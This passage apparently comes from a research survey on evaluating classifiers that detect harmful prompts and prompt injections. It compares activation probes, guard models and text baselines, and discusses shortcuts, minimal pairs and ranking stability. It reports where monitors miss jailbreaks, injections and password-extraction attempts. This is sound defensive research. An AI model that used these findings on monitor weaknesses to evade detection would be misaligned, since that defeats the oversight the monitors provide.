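The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues appear, from their percentages, to have used 200 HarmBench prompts, while Fomin used 400. Still, the probe with more varied training data caught more harmful prompts and made almost no false alarms on Dolly. Taking the reading at the end of the prompt template instead of the end of the user's message, a few tokens earlier, raised the share of HarmBench prompts caught to 65.0% without adding false alarms on Dolly.

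David and Fomin trained a probe on a dozen datasets other than HarmBench and got an AUROC of about 0.81 for HarmBench prompts against their shared pool of benign prompts. The AUROC rose to 0.91 when they appended an instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign. On average over the datasets, an instruction to classify the input as "A" or "B" helped Llama's probe almost as much as the malicious-or-benign instruction. They do not claim that the probe detects actual harmfulness.

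The information was probably available to the probes that failed. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether each prompt was safe, the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.5% of HarmBench and at least 99.8% of Alpaca and Dolly. This test is easy because few prompts in Alpaca and Dolly sound dangerous, but the probes still failed it.

The second premise is therefore true of probes trained on one narrow source, but much less true of probes trained on many. The first premise is too strong, because a probe trained on one collection of questions may have learned a real sign of harm that happens to be absent from HarmBench prompts.

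### Phrasing and content

A low transfer score doesn't show what the probe was responding to. To find out, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions, across three models, four harmful datasets and two benign ones. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, and the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

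These are the results for AdvBench with the Llama-3.1-8B probe:

| | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Nearly all flagged | Not tested |
| Harmless content | 79.4% flagged | 4.0% flagged |

The bottom row is strong evidence that phrasing matters, because the content is harmless in both cells. The evidence that content doesn't matter is weaker. Replacing the dangerous words lowered the share of flagged prompts, and the study doesn't report whether each bomb prompt scored higher than its bread version. If each did, a higher threshold would have separated them. Filling the empty cell by testing reworded harmful prompts would show whether the probe still flags them, using content as well as phrasing, or lets them through, relying on phrasing alone.

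Other checks support the same conclusion as the bottom row. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts. Probes on the first layer of three models, where the network has done little to combine words into meanings, reached 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar datasets. Logistic regression and a small neural network did no better than the original method on the harmless versions.

Naive Bayes also achieves high accuracy on familiar datasets, which Wang and colleagues take as a further sign that probes match surface patterns. The comparison shows that the datasets are easy, but it does not show what the probes use, because two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

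### Removing shortcuts

If a probe depends on shortcuts, removing them should change its score. Two studies tried this, with opposite results.

*The Illusion of Intent*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, removed the words that best predicted the label. AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 across several language models. The probes clearly depended on those words, but losing that evidence alone should have lowered AUROC only to about 0.5. A probe that scores below 0.10 ranks benign prompts above harmful ones more than nine times out of ten. Deleting words may leave broken text that the probe treats differently. The most predictive words may also be the ones that make a prompt harmful. Without "bomb", a request for bomb-making instructions is no longer clearly a request for anything dangerous, so even a perfect detector would fail to flag it.

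Fomin removed shortcuts from the probe instead of the text. The probe in this experiment used the sparse features from Llama's autoencoder. For each feature *j*, Fomin calculated how much of its weight survived when one dataset was missing from the training data:

*r_j* = min*ᵢ* *w_j*⁽⁻*ⁱ*⁾ / *w_j*

Here *w_j* is the feature's weight when all the datasets are included, and *w_j*⁽⁻*ⁱ*⁾ is its weight without dataset *i*. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if it kept no more than half its weight, and 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights met this criterion. Removing all 14 changed the average AUROC on datasets with both classes from 0.867 to 0.866. AUROC rose by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another.

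Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. Fomin's explanation is that other features carry the same information, which is plausible because 14 of 131,072 features is a tiny share. The result is evidence against a few identifiable shortcuts causing the drop, but it doesn't rule out a dependence on dataset style spread over hundreds of features.

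The measure may also count useful features as shortcuts. Six of the shortcuts depended on Mosscap, which consists of attempts to extract a password. A feature that detects such attempts would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, even though it is a good sign of that attack. The number of shortcuts also depends on the cut-off, which was set at half. With a cut-off of 30%, 14% of the top 50 features are shortcuts, and with 70%, 56% are.

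### Comparing probes with the text alone

Another approach is to test whether a probe beats a text-only classifier on prompts whose words don't give the label away. Tsatsos did this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* using XSTest, which pairs each type of safe prompt with unsafe ones that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos held out one type at a time, together with its unsafe counterpart, and trained on the rest. The best text-only classifier used runs of three to five characters.

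Tsatsos then trained on all of XSTest and tested on prompts from OR-Bench, ranking 655 toxic ones against 1,319 near-miss benign ones:

| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Near misses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
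| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

On XSTest, the probes beat the text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20, so they were using information beyond word and character counts. On OR-Bench, the margin was 0.03 to 0.20, and for Llama it was small enough that the confidence intervals overlapped.

At the default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the near misses and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. A probe that responded only to how alarming a prompt sounds would flag near misses about as often as toxic prompts, while one that responded only to harm would flag them about as rarely as Alpaca instructions. These probes fell in between, which fits Tsatsos's conclusion that they partly detect the appearance of harm. Some of the apparent errors may be mislabeled prompts, since OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process.

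The choice of text baseline also matters. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compared 38 ways of reading activations on 15 language models. One was Latent Guard, an existing monitor that compares a prompt's activations at every layer with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers also trained a classifier on sentence embeddings, which a small separate language model computes from the text.

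On familiar data every method was nearly perfect: AUROC was at least 0.998 for the activation-based monitors and 0.96 to 0.98 for word counts. The real test was a set of 2,248 prompts with misleading wording. The harmful ones used slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak tactics. The benign ones had jailbreak wrappers too, or alarming words, as in "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination." For the methods that read activations, the table gives the median over the 15 models:

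| Method | Training prompts per class | AUROC, misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard, original recipe | 100 | 0.62 |
| Latent Guard, more data | 2,000 | 0.65 |
| Word counts | 2,000 | 0.75 |
| Sentence embeddings | 2,000 | 0.794 |
| Linear probe | 2,000 | 0.809 |
| Llama Guard 3, as released | – | 0.811 |

The word-count classifier beat the original Latent Guard on every model. It was trained on 20 times as much data, but training Latent Guard on the same amount barely improved it. The linear probe beat the word-count classifier, by a clear margin on 14 of the 15 models, and did about as well as the sentence embeddings.

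A tie with sentence embeddings is weaker evidence against a probe than a tie with word counts, because embeddings represent some of a sentence's meaning and a probe that matches them may be detecting meaning too. The tie does show that the large model's activations added little to what a much smaller model could extract from the same text. The exception was prompts with persuasive wording, on which the linear probe's AUROC was about 0.11 higher than that of the sentence embeddings, and it was higher on all 15 models.

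Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result in favour of probes in *Latent Safety Probes*. They trained probes on one source and tested them, unchanged, on labelled prompts from another. The probes' AUROC was 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a word-count classifier. This gap of more than 0.26 is hard to explain if the probes only count words. However, the probes could still be responding to dangerous topics or an alarming tone, and testing for this requires benign prompts that closely resemble harmful ones.

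### Probes that follow the model's refusal

A probe can also detect that the model is about to refuse. Refusal usually coincides with harm, so such a probe can transfer well, but it will tend to miss harmful requests that the model would answer. Those are the requests for which an operator most needs a separate check.

Mishra and colleagues tested this by reading activations at two points: at the end of the user's instruction, and just before the model starts its reply. They then used the fact that models disagree about what to refuse. Take the prompts that exactly one of two models, A and B, refused. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which the score from model A predicts A's own refusals among these prompts, and let π_BA be the same for B. The measure is

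Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both scores depended only on the prompt, Π would be 0, because any success in predicting A's refusals would be an equal failure in predicting B's. Π is positive when each score tracks its own model's refusals. For Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply. Using the model's own probability of opening with a refusal as the score gave a Π of 0.45.

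Moving Latent Guard to the later point raised its AUROC on the misleading prompts from 0.62 to 0.78. With its threshold set to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, it caught 44% of the harmful prompts. The model refused 32% of them, according to a search for standard refusal phrases. But that search missed refusals worded differently, and in a sample of 135 replies to harmful prompts that it had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. So the transfer score rose mostly because Latent Guard detected the model's own decision more accurately. The false alarms fit this account, because when Gemma-3-12B refused a harmless request for containing the word "murder", Latent Guard also flagged it at the later point.

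### Minimal pairs

The cleanest way to test whether a classifier detects harm rather than wording is to compare prompts that differ only in what makes one of them harmful. For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built six datasets of these minimal pairs, each with at least a million training examples and a test set of 36,000. Wei works at the AI developer Anthropic.

Public datasets were unsuitable for measuring how probes improve with more labels. In many of them, the words alone reveal the label, so a probe scores almost perfectly after 32 examples and has little room to improve. Others run out of examples while the probe is still improving.

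| Dataset | What the two examples share | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | A factual statement about a person or thing | The answer, such as which service someone joined |
| Sycophancy | A user's claim and the assistant's agreement | Whether the claim is true |
| Policy violation | A piece of content | The policy clause shown with it |
| General harm | Most of the words of a request | The words that make it harmful |
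| Jailbreak | One of 261 jailbreak wrappers | Whether the request inside is harmful |
| Prompt injection | One of 65 injection templates | Whether the request inside is harmful |

For general harm, Wu and Wei took requests from 31 public sources and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, rewrite each one as a real person might type it. Claude also wrote a harmless version of each request, using as many of the same words as possible. One request asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and the harmless version asks the same about stage money. A classifier could still learn that "stage" means harmless, so Wu and Wei tracked words that kept appearing in only the harmful or only the harmless versions and used them in the opposite version in later pairs. In the jailbreak and injection datasets, both members of each pair have the same wrapper, so a classifier can't use the wrapper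 to predict the label.

On these datasets, probe error, defined as *E* = 1 − AUROC, follows two regular patterns. With a million labels, it falls as the language model grows:

*E*(*N*) = *A* × *N*^−α

*N* is the number of parameters in billions. For Qwen2.5 models and a probe that reads every layer and token, *A* was 0.15 and α was 0.22 on true and false statements. Doubling the model's size therefore multiplies the error by about 0.86. The measured error fell from 0.18 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 0.056 for the 72-billion-parameter model.

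With fewer labels, the error lies between chance, which is 0.5, and that minimum:

*E*(*N*, *D*) = *E*(*N*) + (0.5 − *E*(*N*)) × *B* / (*B* + *D*√*N*)

*D* is the number of labels, and *B* was 3,400. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.68 with 1,000 labels and 0.90 with 100,000. Adding more labels would hardly help, because the minimum error for a model of this size is about 0.10. Larger models need fewer labels. The smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 8,200 to get halfway from chance to its minimum error, and the largest needed 240.

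The same two formulas fitted the other datasets and four more model families, with different constants. The fit was loosest for policy violations, whose labels are probably noisier. By fitting the formulas to a family's smaller models, Wu and Wei predicted the next model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

These results bear on the argument about shortcuts because they show that activations contain information that separates examples with nearly the same words. This information is easier to extract from larger models, but extracting it takes many labels. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on at most 1,000 prompts. With that few examples, a mid-sized model's probe is still far from its best at telling true statements from false ones. An easy distinction also already separated the classes in their prompts, so there was little need for the probes to learn a difficult one.

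However, Wu and Wei's scores don't measure transfer, because the same procedure produced the training pairs and the new test pairs. In the general-harm data, a request's label depends on its side of the pair, not on a separate judgement of the request. Claude may also write the harmless twins in a recognisable way that tracking single words does not remove.

### Controls for a transfer test

A text-only baseline is the easiest control to run. The evaluator trains it on the same prompts as the probe and scores both on the same target. Tsatsos recommends doing this for every probe, on at least one dataset that the probe was not trained on. If the two tie on an easy target, the evaluator needs a harder one before drawing conclusions about the probe. A classifier on sentence embeddings is a useful second baseline when the evaluator wants to know whether reading the large model's activations is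 worth the extra work.

Baselines can also expose faults in the data. Li and colleagues found that the prompts in an early test set carried item numbers that correlated with the label, and they fixed the numbering for a later study. In another of their tests, where the task was to detect whether a model's answer was unsafe, answer length alone gave an AUROC of 0.995 for Llama.

Some researchers use the baseline to choose the prompts. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) started with 161,430 harmful jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and trained a word-count classifier to tell them from the benign ones. The researchers kept the half that the classifier separated worst and repeated the process until word counts no longer distinguished the two sets. A probe that succeeds on the remaining prompts must be using something other than word frequencies. But these prompts are unusual by design, so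 a score on them is a poor estimate of performance on ordinary traffic.

The next control is a set of benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, and it should include more than one kind. Mishra and colleagues trained a linear probe on data that included many harmless requests with alarming words. When they set its threshold on benign prompts of that kind, the probe caught far more harmful prompts than the model refused, at the same false alarm rate. But at that threshold the probe also flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, while the model refused only 4% of them.

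Minimal pairs, which match each harmful prompt with a nearly identical harmless one, are the most demanding control. Evaluations that use them should report the share of pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher (50% by chance) and the share of harmless prompts that the classifier flags. Both are needed because a classifier can rank every pair correctly and still flag every harmless prompt if its threshold is too low. If the two prompts in each pair get the same score, the classifier is responding only to what they have in common.

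The pairs should come from a different source than the training data, or the result may not carry over to new prompts. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) combines several of these controls. It ranks each attack against a matching clean example in applications the probes were not trained on, counts false alarms on harmless look-alikes, and reports a word-count classifier's results alongside the probes' results.

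## Whether the same method wins on every pair

An evaluator who has scored several classifiers on several pairs usually wants to recommend one classifier. The choice is easy if one scores highest on every pair. Often none does, and the classifier with the best average may lose to a rival on most pairs.

### Measuring how stable a ranking is

Suppose three methods have these AUROCs on three pairs:

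| Method | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Mean | Average rank | Pairs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Guard model | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Text-only classifier | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.67 | 0 |

Ranking stability is the extent to which the methods keep the same order from pair to pair. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which checks every matchup of two methods:

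τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

*C* is the number of matchups with the same winner on both pairs, and *D* is the number with different winners. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Between pairs 1 and 2, only the probe and the guard model swap places, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Between pairs 1 and 3, the probe falls behind both other methods, so tau is (1 − 2)/3 = −0.33.

Average rank and the share of pairs won summarise each method's record but ignore the size of a lead. The worst-pair score and regret take it into account. The worst-pair score is a method's lowest score on any pair, here 0.60 for the probe and 0.80 for the guard model. Regret is the gap between the best score on a pair and the score of a method chosen from the results on another pair. Someone who picked the probe because it won pair 1 would have a regret of 0.01 on pair 2 and 0.20 on pair 3.

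Tau counts every swap equally, even when the two methods are nearly tied. The probe leads the guard model by 0.02 on pair 1 and trails it by 0.01 on pair 2, and a new sample of prompts could change either result. Against the text-only classifier, the probe is 0.20 ahead on pair 1 and 0.15 behind on pair 3. With test sets of reasonable size, both of these gaps are larger than their uncertainty, so the order does reverse.

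Resampling the prompts can show how easily a ranking changes. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) ranked six chat models by how often a judge model found their answers to HarmBench harmful, using 12 wordings of the judge's instructions. The mean rank correlation (tau) between wordings was 0.89. Zhang then resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet swapped places between at least two wordings in 84% of the resamples, whereas eight of the 15 possible pairings of models did so in 1% or fewer. An evaluator of classifiers could similarly resample each target's prompts and count how often two classifiers swap places from one pair of training data and target prompts to another.

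### Three probes on 17 datasets

Fomin compared three probes on Llama-3.1-8B with leave-one-dataset-out. The linear probe reads the last layer's activations, the sparse-feature probe reads sparse features from an earlier layer, and the neural network has two layers with 512 hidden units. This table gives their accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, sorted by winner:

| Dataset | Share harmful | Linear | Sparse | Network | Best |
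|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 95% | 63.1% | 26.1% | 60.1% | Linear |
| LLMail | 100% | 71.4% | 58.4% | 45.8% | Linear |
| Yanismiraoui | 100% | 55.8% | 41.9% | 45.6% | Linear |
| Deepset | 37% | 77.7% | 80.6% | 78.4% | Sparse |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 69.1% | 76.6% | 75.6% | Sparse |
| WildJailbreak | 91% | 78.6% | 80.7% | 79.6% | Sparse |
| Enron | 0% | 82.6% | 85.7% | 81.1% | Sparse |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 96.7% | 95.7% | 97.4% | Network |
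| AdvBench | 100% | 90.8% | 92.9% | 97.1% | Network |
| HarmBench | 100% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 44.8% | Network |
| Mosscap | 100% | 79.4% | 65.2% | 84.4% | Network |
| OpenOrca | 0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.9% | Network |
| SoftAge | 0% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 96.4% | Network |
| Qualifire | 40% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 77.8% | Tie |
| InjecAgent | 100% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | Tie |
| 10k Prompts | 0% | 92.4% | 89.1% | 92.4% | Tie |
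| Dolly | 0% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% | Tie |

Accuracy is the true positive rate on the all-harmful datasets and specificity on the all-benign ones. The last three rows below follow from the accuracies above:

| Summary | Linear | Sparse | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled AUROC | 0.912 | 0.838 | 0.841 |
| Accuracy, weighted by dataset size | 81.8% | 74.5% | 80.1% |
| Accuracy, equal weights | 80.6% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
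| Datasets won outright | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Average rank | 2.24 | 2.12 | 1.65 |
| Lowest accuracy | 42.8% | 26.1% | 44.8% |

The linear probe leads on pooled AUROC and on both averages, but it has the worst average rank and comes last on eight datasets. Its lead over the network on the averages depends on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, where the probe caught 71.4% of attacks and the network caught 45.8%. Without LLMail, the network would lead on both averages by about 0.7 points.

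The network beats the linear probe on 11 datasets, loses on four and ties on two, but most of its wins are small. If only leads of more than two points count, each probe wins three datasets and the other 11 are near-ties. Some of the larger leads show that the better probe clearly changes with the dataset. The linear probe got about 2,560 more prompts right on LLMail, and the network got 650 more right on Jayavibhav, each out of roughly 10,000.

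The two-point margin is arbitrary, and it is too wide for scores near 100%. On OpenOrca, the linear probe scored 98.0% and the network 98.9%, a gap within the margin, but the probe flagged about 200 benign prompts and the network about 110.

A Friedman test checks whether average ranks differ by more than random orderings would produce. With a correction for ties, the test gives a p-value of about 0.17 on this table, so the ranks on 17 datasets do not show a clear difference between the three probes. The gap in pooled AUROC is not conclusive either, because differences in scale between the 17 classifiers can distort that measure.

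A classifier may win on some datasets because of where its threshold falls. Fomin also tested Latent Prototype Moderation, which learns no weights and labels a prompt by whether its activations are closer to those of the average harmful prompt or the average benign one. Its size-weighted accuracy was 76.0%, 5.8 points below the linear probe's, but it won on nine of the 17 datasets. Five of those wins were on the all-benign datasets, where flagging fewer prompts raises accuracy. The other four are better evidence, because three were on all-harmful datasets and one was on Jayavibhav, which is half harmful.

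### Other models, layers and attacks

Which method wins also depends on the language model. On Gemma-3-27B, the sparse-feature probe averaged 76.2% accuracy and the linear probe 68.3%, whereas on Llama the linear probe led by 7.3 points. Fomin therefore treats that lead as specific to Llama. Results on one dataset can differ even more between models. The linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

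With Llama-3.3-70B, the winner depends on how the datasets are weighted. When they are weighted by size, a linear probe on layer 50 was slightly more accurate than one on the final layer (83.0% against 82.5%). But the final-layer probe was more accurate on 11 of the 17 datasets, and it led by 81.8% to 77.4% when all datasets had equal weight. It trailed the layer-50 probe most on BIPIA, the largest dataset, which contains almost one in six of the prompts.

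Fomin also tried seven combinations of layer and token position for the linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Layer | Token read | Size-weighted accuracy | Datasets won outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | End of user's message | 82.3% | 1 |
| 31 | End of user's message | 81.8% | 0 |
| 31 | End of template | 78.9% | 4 |
| 27 | End of template | 76.5% | 5 |
| 25 | End of user's message | 74.2% | 1 |
| 23 | End of user's message | 71.9% | 1 |
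| 19 | End of user's message | 71.6% | 3 |

The setting with the best average did best on only one dataset, LLMail. Reading layer 27 at the end of the template did best on five datasets, but it detected only 24.1% of LLMail's attacks, compared with 84.0% for the same layer at the end of the user's message. Layer 19 has the lowest average but did best on three datasets, by small margins.

The clearest reversals appear when Fomin compares the linear probe with ready-made systems by type of attack. For each comparison, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that it flagged the same share of benign prompts as its rival:

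| Type of attack | Llama Guard | Probe at 3.0% false positives | Prompt-Guard 2 | Probe at 0.4% | Prompted judge | Probe at 4.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% | 36.7% | 45.8% | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 20.4% | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Injections in external material | 27.4% | 60.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 15.2% | 54.1% | 100.0% | 11.5% | 31.8% | 63.4% |

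Llama Guard beats the probe only on plain harmful requests, which are also the only prompts on which the probe beats Prompt-Guard 2. The paper's introduction says that probes outperform Prompt-Guard 2 on injections at matched false positive rates, but at matched rates the probe catches 20.5% of injections and Prompt-Guard 2 catches 37.3%. The probe's low figure is partly due to the strict threshold, since it catches 60.4% of the same injections when allowed to flag 3.0% of benign prompts.

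Classifiers' recall can be compared fairly only when their false positive rates match. Deepset's injection detector caught at least 96.6% of the attacks of each type it was tested on, so it would rank at or near the top by recall alone, but it also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts.

### Eight versions of one probe

Rankings can change even between versions of the same probe. David and Fomin added a short text after the user's prompt and trained a linear probe on the activations at its end. They compared seven such texts with no added text, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B. Each version has nine shared-benign AUROCs per model, one for each benchmark with harmful prompts. These are the average changes from adding each text, in points of AUROC (0.01 is one point):

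| Added text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| Make a decision, in prose | +2.14 | −0.25 | +0.41 |
| Classify by grammar | +2.00 | +0.85 | +2.33 |
| Classify by length | −1.56 | +1.22 | +3.09 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

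The malicious-or-benign instruction raised AUROC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. That is good evidence that it beats adding nothing, but not that it is the best text to add. David and Fomin give results by dataset for four of the eight versions, and these are the numbers of datasets on which each had the highest AUROC:

| Model | No added text | Read carefully | A or B | Malicious or benign |
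|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The request to read carefully had almost no average effect on Llama because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out. It raised AUROC from 80.0 to 88.7 on Deepset and from 80.9 to 88.4 on HarmBench, but lowered it from 82.8 to 63.4 on Mosscap, the set of password attacks. Leaving out Mosscap would change the average effect from −0.4 to +1.9 points. David and Fomin therefore report results for each dataset.

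The request to read carefully is treated as a fairer baseline than no text, because any added text moves the point at which the probe reads the activations. The two main classification instructions beat this baseline in 38 of 52 comparisons.

On Llama, the malicious-or-benign and A-or-B instructions have nearly the same AUROC. But at a 1% false positive rate, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised the share of harmful prompts caught by 19.6 points on average, while the A-or-B instruction lowered it by 8.4.

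The best text also depended on how the probe combined activations. David and Fomin tested four designs that use all the tokens on two layers of each model, for 24 combinations. The request to read carefully was outright best in six of them, the length question in five, the unrelated fact in three, and the malicious-or-benign and A-or-B instructions in two each. One combination did best with no added text, and five were tied. The best texts were usually within about a point of each other, so many of these differences in ranking are near-ties. Averaged over five texts, adding text still raised AUROC in 22 of the 24 combinations.

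Gains were largest where the probe started weakest, with a correlation of −0.78 between starting AUROC and improvement. David and Fomin acknowledge that part of this is arithmetic, because a probe that already scores 98.3 on AdvBench can gain at most 1.7 points. The order of the versions on such easy datasets is not very informative.

### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Of the new prompts, 135 are harmful and 10 benign. Separate scores for public and new prompts are available for nine of the guards. The table gives accuracy, with each guard's rank in brackets:

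| Guard model | All prompts | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.3% (1) | 91.0% (1) | 33.8% (5) |
| WildGuard 7B | 82.8% (2) | 87.1% (2) | 41.5% (4) |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 81.0% (3) | 84.8% (3) | 46.9% (3) |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% (4) | 66.2% (4) | 27.6% (7) |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 60.7% (5) | 64.8% (5) | 24.1% (9) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% (6) | 60.9% (6) | 51.0% (1) |
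| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 55.5% (7) | 56.2% (8) | 49.7% (2) |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% (8) | 57.5% (7) | 29.7% (6) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% (9) | 51.1% (9) | 24.8% (8) |
| LlamaGuard 7B (community version) | 38.0% (10) | – | – |

Nine in ten prompts are public, so the overall ranking is almost the same as the public one. It barely predicts the ranking on new prompts. Of the 36 pairs among the nine guards, 19 have the same winner on public and new prompts and 17 do not, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.06.

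Young puts the margin of error on the new prompts at ±8.2 points. The top three guards on those prompts are within 4.1 points of each other, so their order is uncertain. The reversal between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 1B is much too large to come from a near-tie. Qwen3Guard leads by 30.1 points on public prompts and trails by 17.2 on new ones.

The two sets also have different shares of harmful prompts, about 62% in the public set and 93% in the new one. A guard that flagged everything would get 93% accuracy on the new prompts, far more than any real guard in the table. Accuracy on that set is therefore close to recall, and false alarms barely lower it.

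Young's figures roughly separate the two effects. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public harmful prompts but only 29% to 36% of the new ones, so its recall fell sharply. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop in accuracy, 6.5 points, but its recall may not have fallen at all, since it caught about half of the public harmful prompts and 46% to 53% of the new ones.

Young recommends judging guards primarily by how well they generalise, not by overall accuracy. The drop in score from public to new prompts is a poor measure of this, because a guard that answered at random would have a drop of about zero. Operators care about the score on new prompts and the false positive rate, not the size of the drop.

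Replies without a clear verdict also affect the ranking. Granite Guardian 3.2 flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and let 12.5% through, so more than a third of its replies to harmful prompts apparently contained no clear verdict. Young counts these as errors. An operator who also blocked every prompt that got no clear verdict would catch 87.5% of harmful prompts with this guard, more than the 82.0% Young reports for Qwen3Guard, but would block about a third of benign prompts.

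Young acknowledges that the study can't show whether Qwen3Guard was trained on the public test prompts, and that the new prompts may over-represent attack styles Young expected to succeed.

### Rank correlations in other studies

No study of harmful-request classifiers appears to report rank correlations across source–target pairs. The closest evidence concerns detectors of prompt injections in the material that AI agents read. *Passing the Test You Trained On* ranked 15 detectors by the share of attacks they caught at a 1% false positive rate. Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.01 for BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 for BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 for AgentDojo and τ-bench, which both simulate agents using tools. A tau of 0.28 means that about 64% of detector pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

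The detectors' ranking by false alarms, measured as the share of benign tool outputs they flagged, was more consistent, with a tau of 0.67 between the two agent benchmarks. An operator could therefore learn more from one benchmark about which detectors raise too many false alarms than about which catch the most attacks.

Even when tau is low, a detector can rank high on several benchmarks. The Horizon-Labs detector ranked first on both agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and third on BIPIA. PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA, where it caught 95.1% of attacks, but it caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo, 80 points below the Horizon-Labs detector. Someone who chose the Horizon-Labs detector for its AgentDojo score would also have the best detector on τ-bench, but its score on BIPIA would be 57 points below PIGuard's.

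In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, the best detector changes with both the target and the measure. The researchers scored detectors by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign prompts. On the target with harmful requests, HarmBench against Alpaca, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model scored highest, at about 0.75. But another language model, RoBERTa, combined with hand-written rules, caught more attacks at a 5% false positive rate (58.8% against 52.2%). On injections against near-miss benign prompts, a word-count classifier had the highest macro-F1, about 0.81, although it scored only 0.60 on familiar prompts. DeBERTa caught more attacks than the word-count classifier at a 5% false positive rate (60.0% against 54.5%), but this is at most a near-tie because DeBERTa's result had a standard deviation of 37 points over three training samples.

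*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) ranked image models on four collections of blood-cell images, using each collection in turn as the source and the others as targets. With a linear classifier on each model, the rank correlation between source and target ranged from 0.20 to 0.68 over the 12 pairs, with a median of 0.45. In eight of the pairs, the best model on the source was not the best on the target. With a nearest-neighbour classifier instead, the median correlation rose to 0.65. Any evaluation that tests harmful-request classifiers on every source-target pair could easily report the same range, median and number of pairs where the best model changes.

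Some researchers compare more than two rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found a W of 0.10 for 12 AI models on four benchmarks of agents' safety. The average W of *m* random rankings is 1/*m*, or 0.25 for four benchmarks, so 0.10 is no sign of agreement. Fomin's three probes also have a W of 0.10, but over 17 datasets, where chance would give 0.06.

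### Why rankings move

Training data is one reason the winner changes from pair to pair. PIGuard's developers had trained it on more than 1,100 full inputs from BIPIA, which explains its lead there. For much the same reason, the guard models that Liu and colleagues tested fell below their base models when the policy was unfamiliar. Similar targets tend to give similar rankings. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guard models in eight domains and found that their strengths differed between domains but were consistent within a domain, for example across different kinds of social media.

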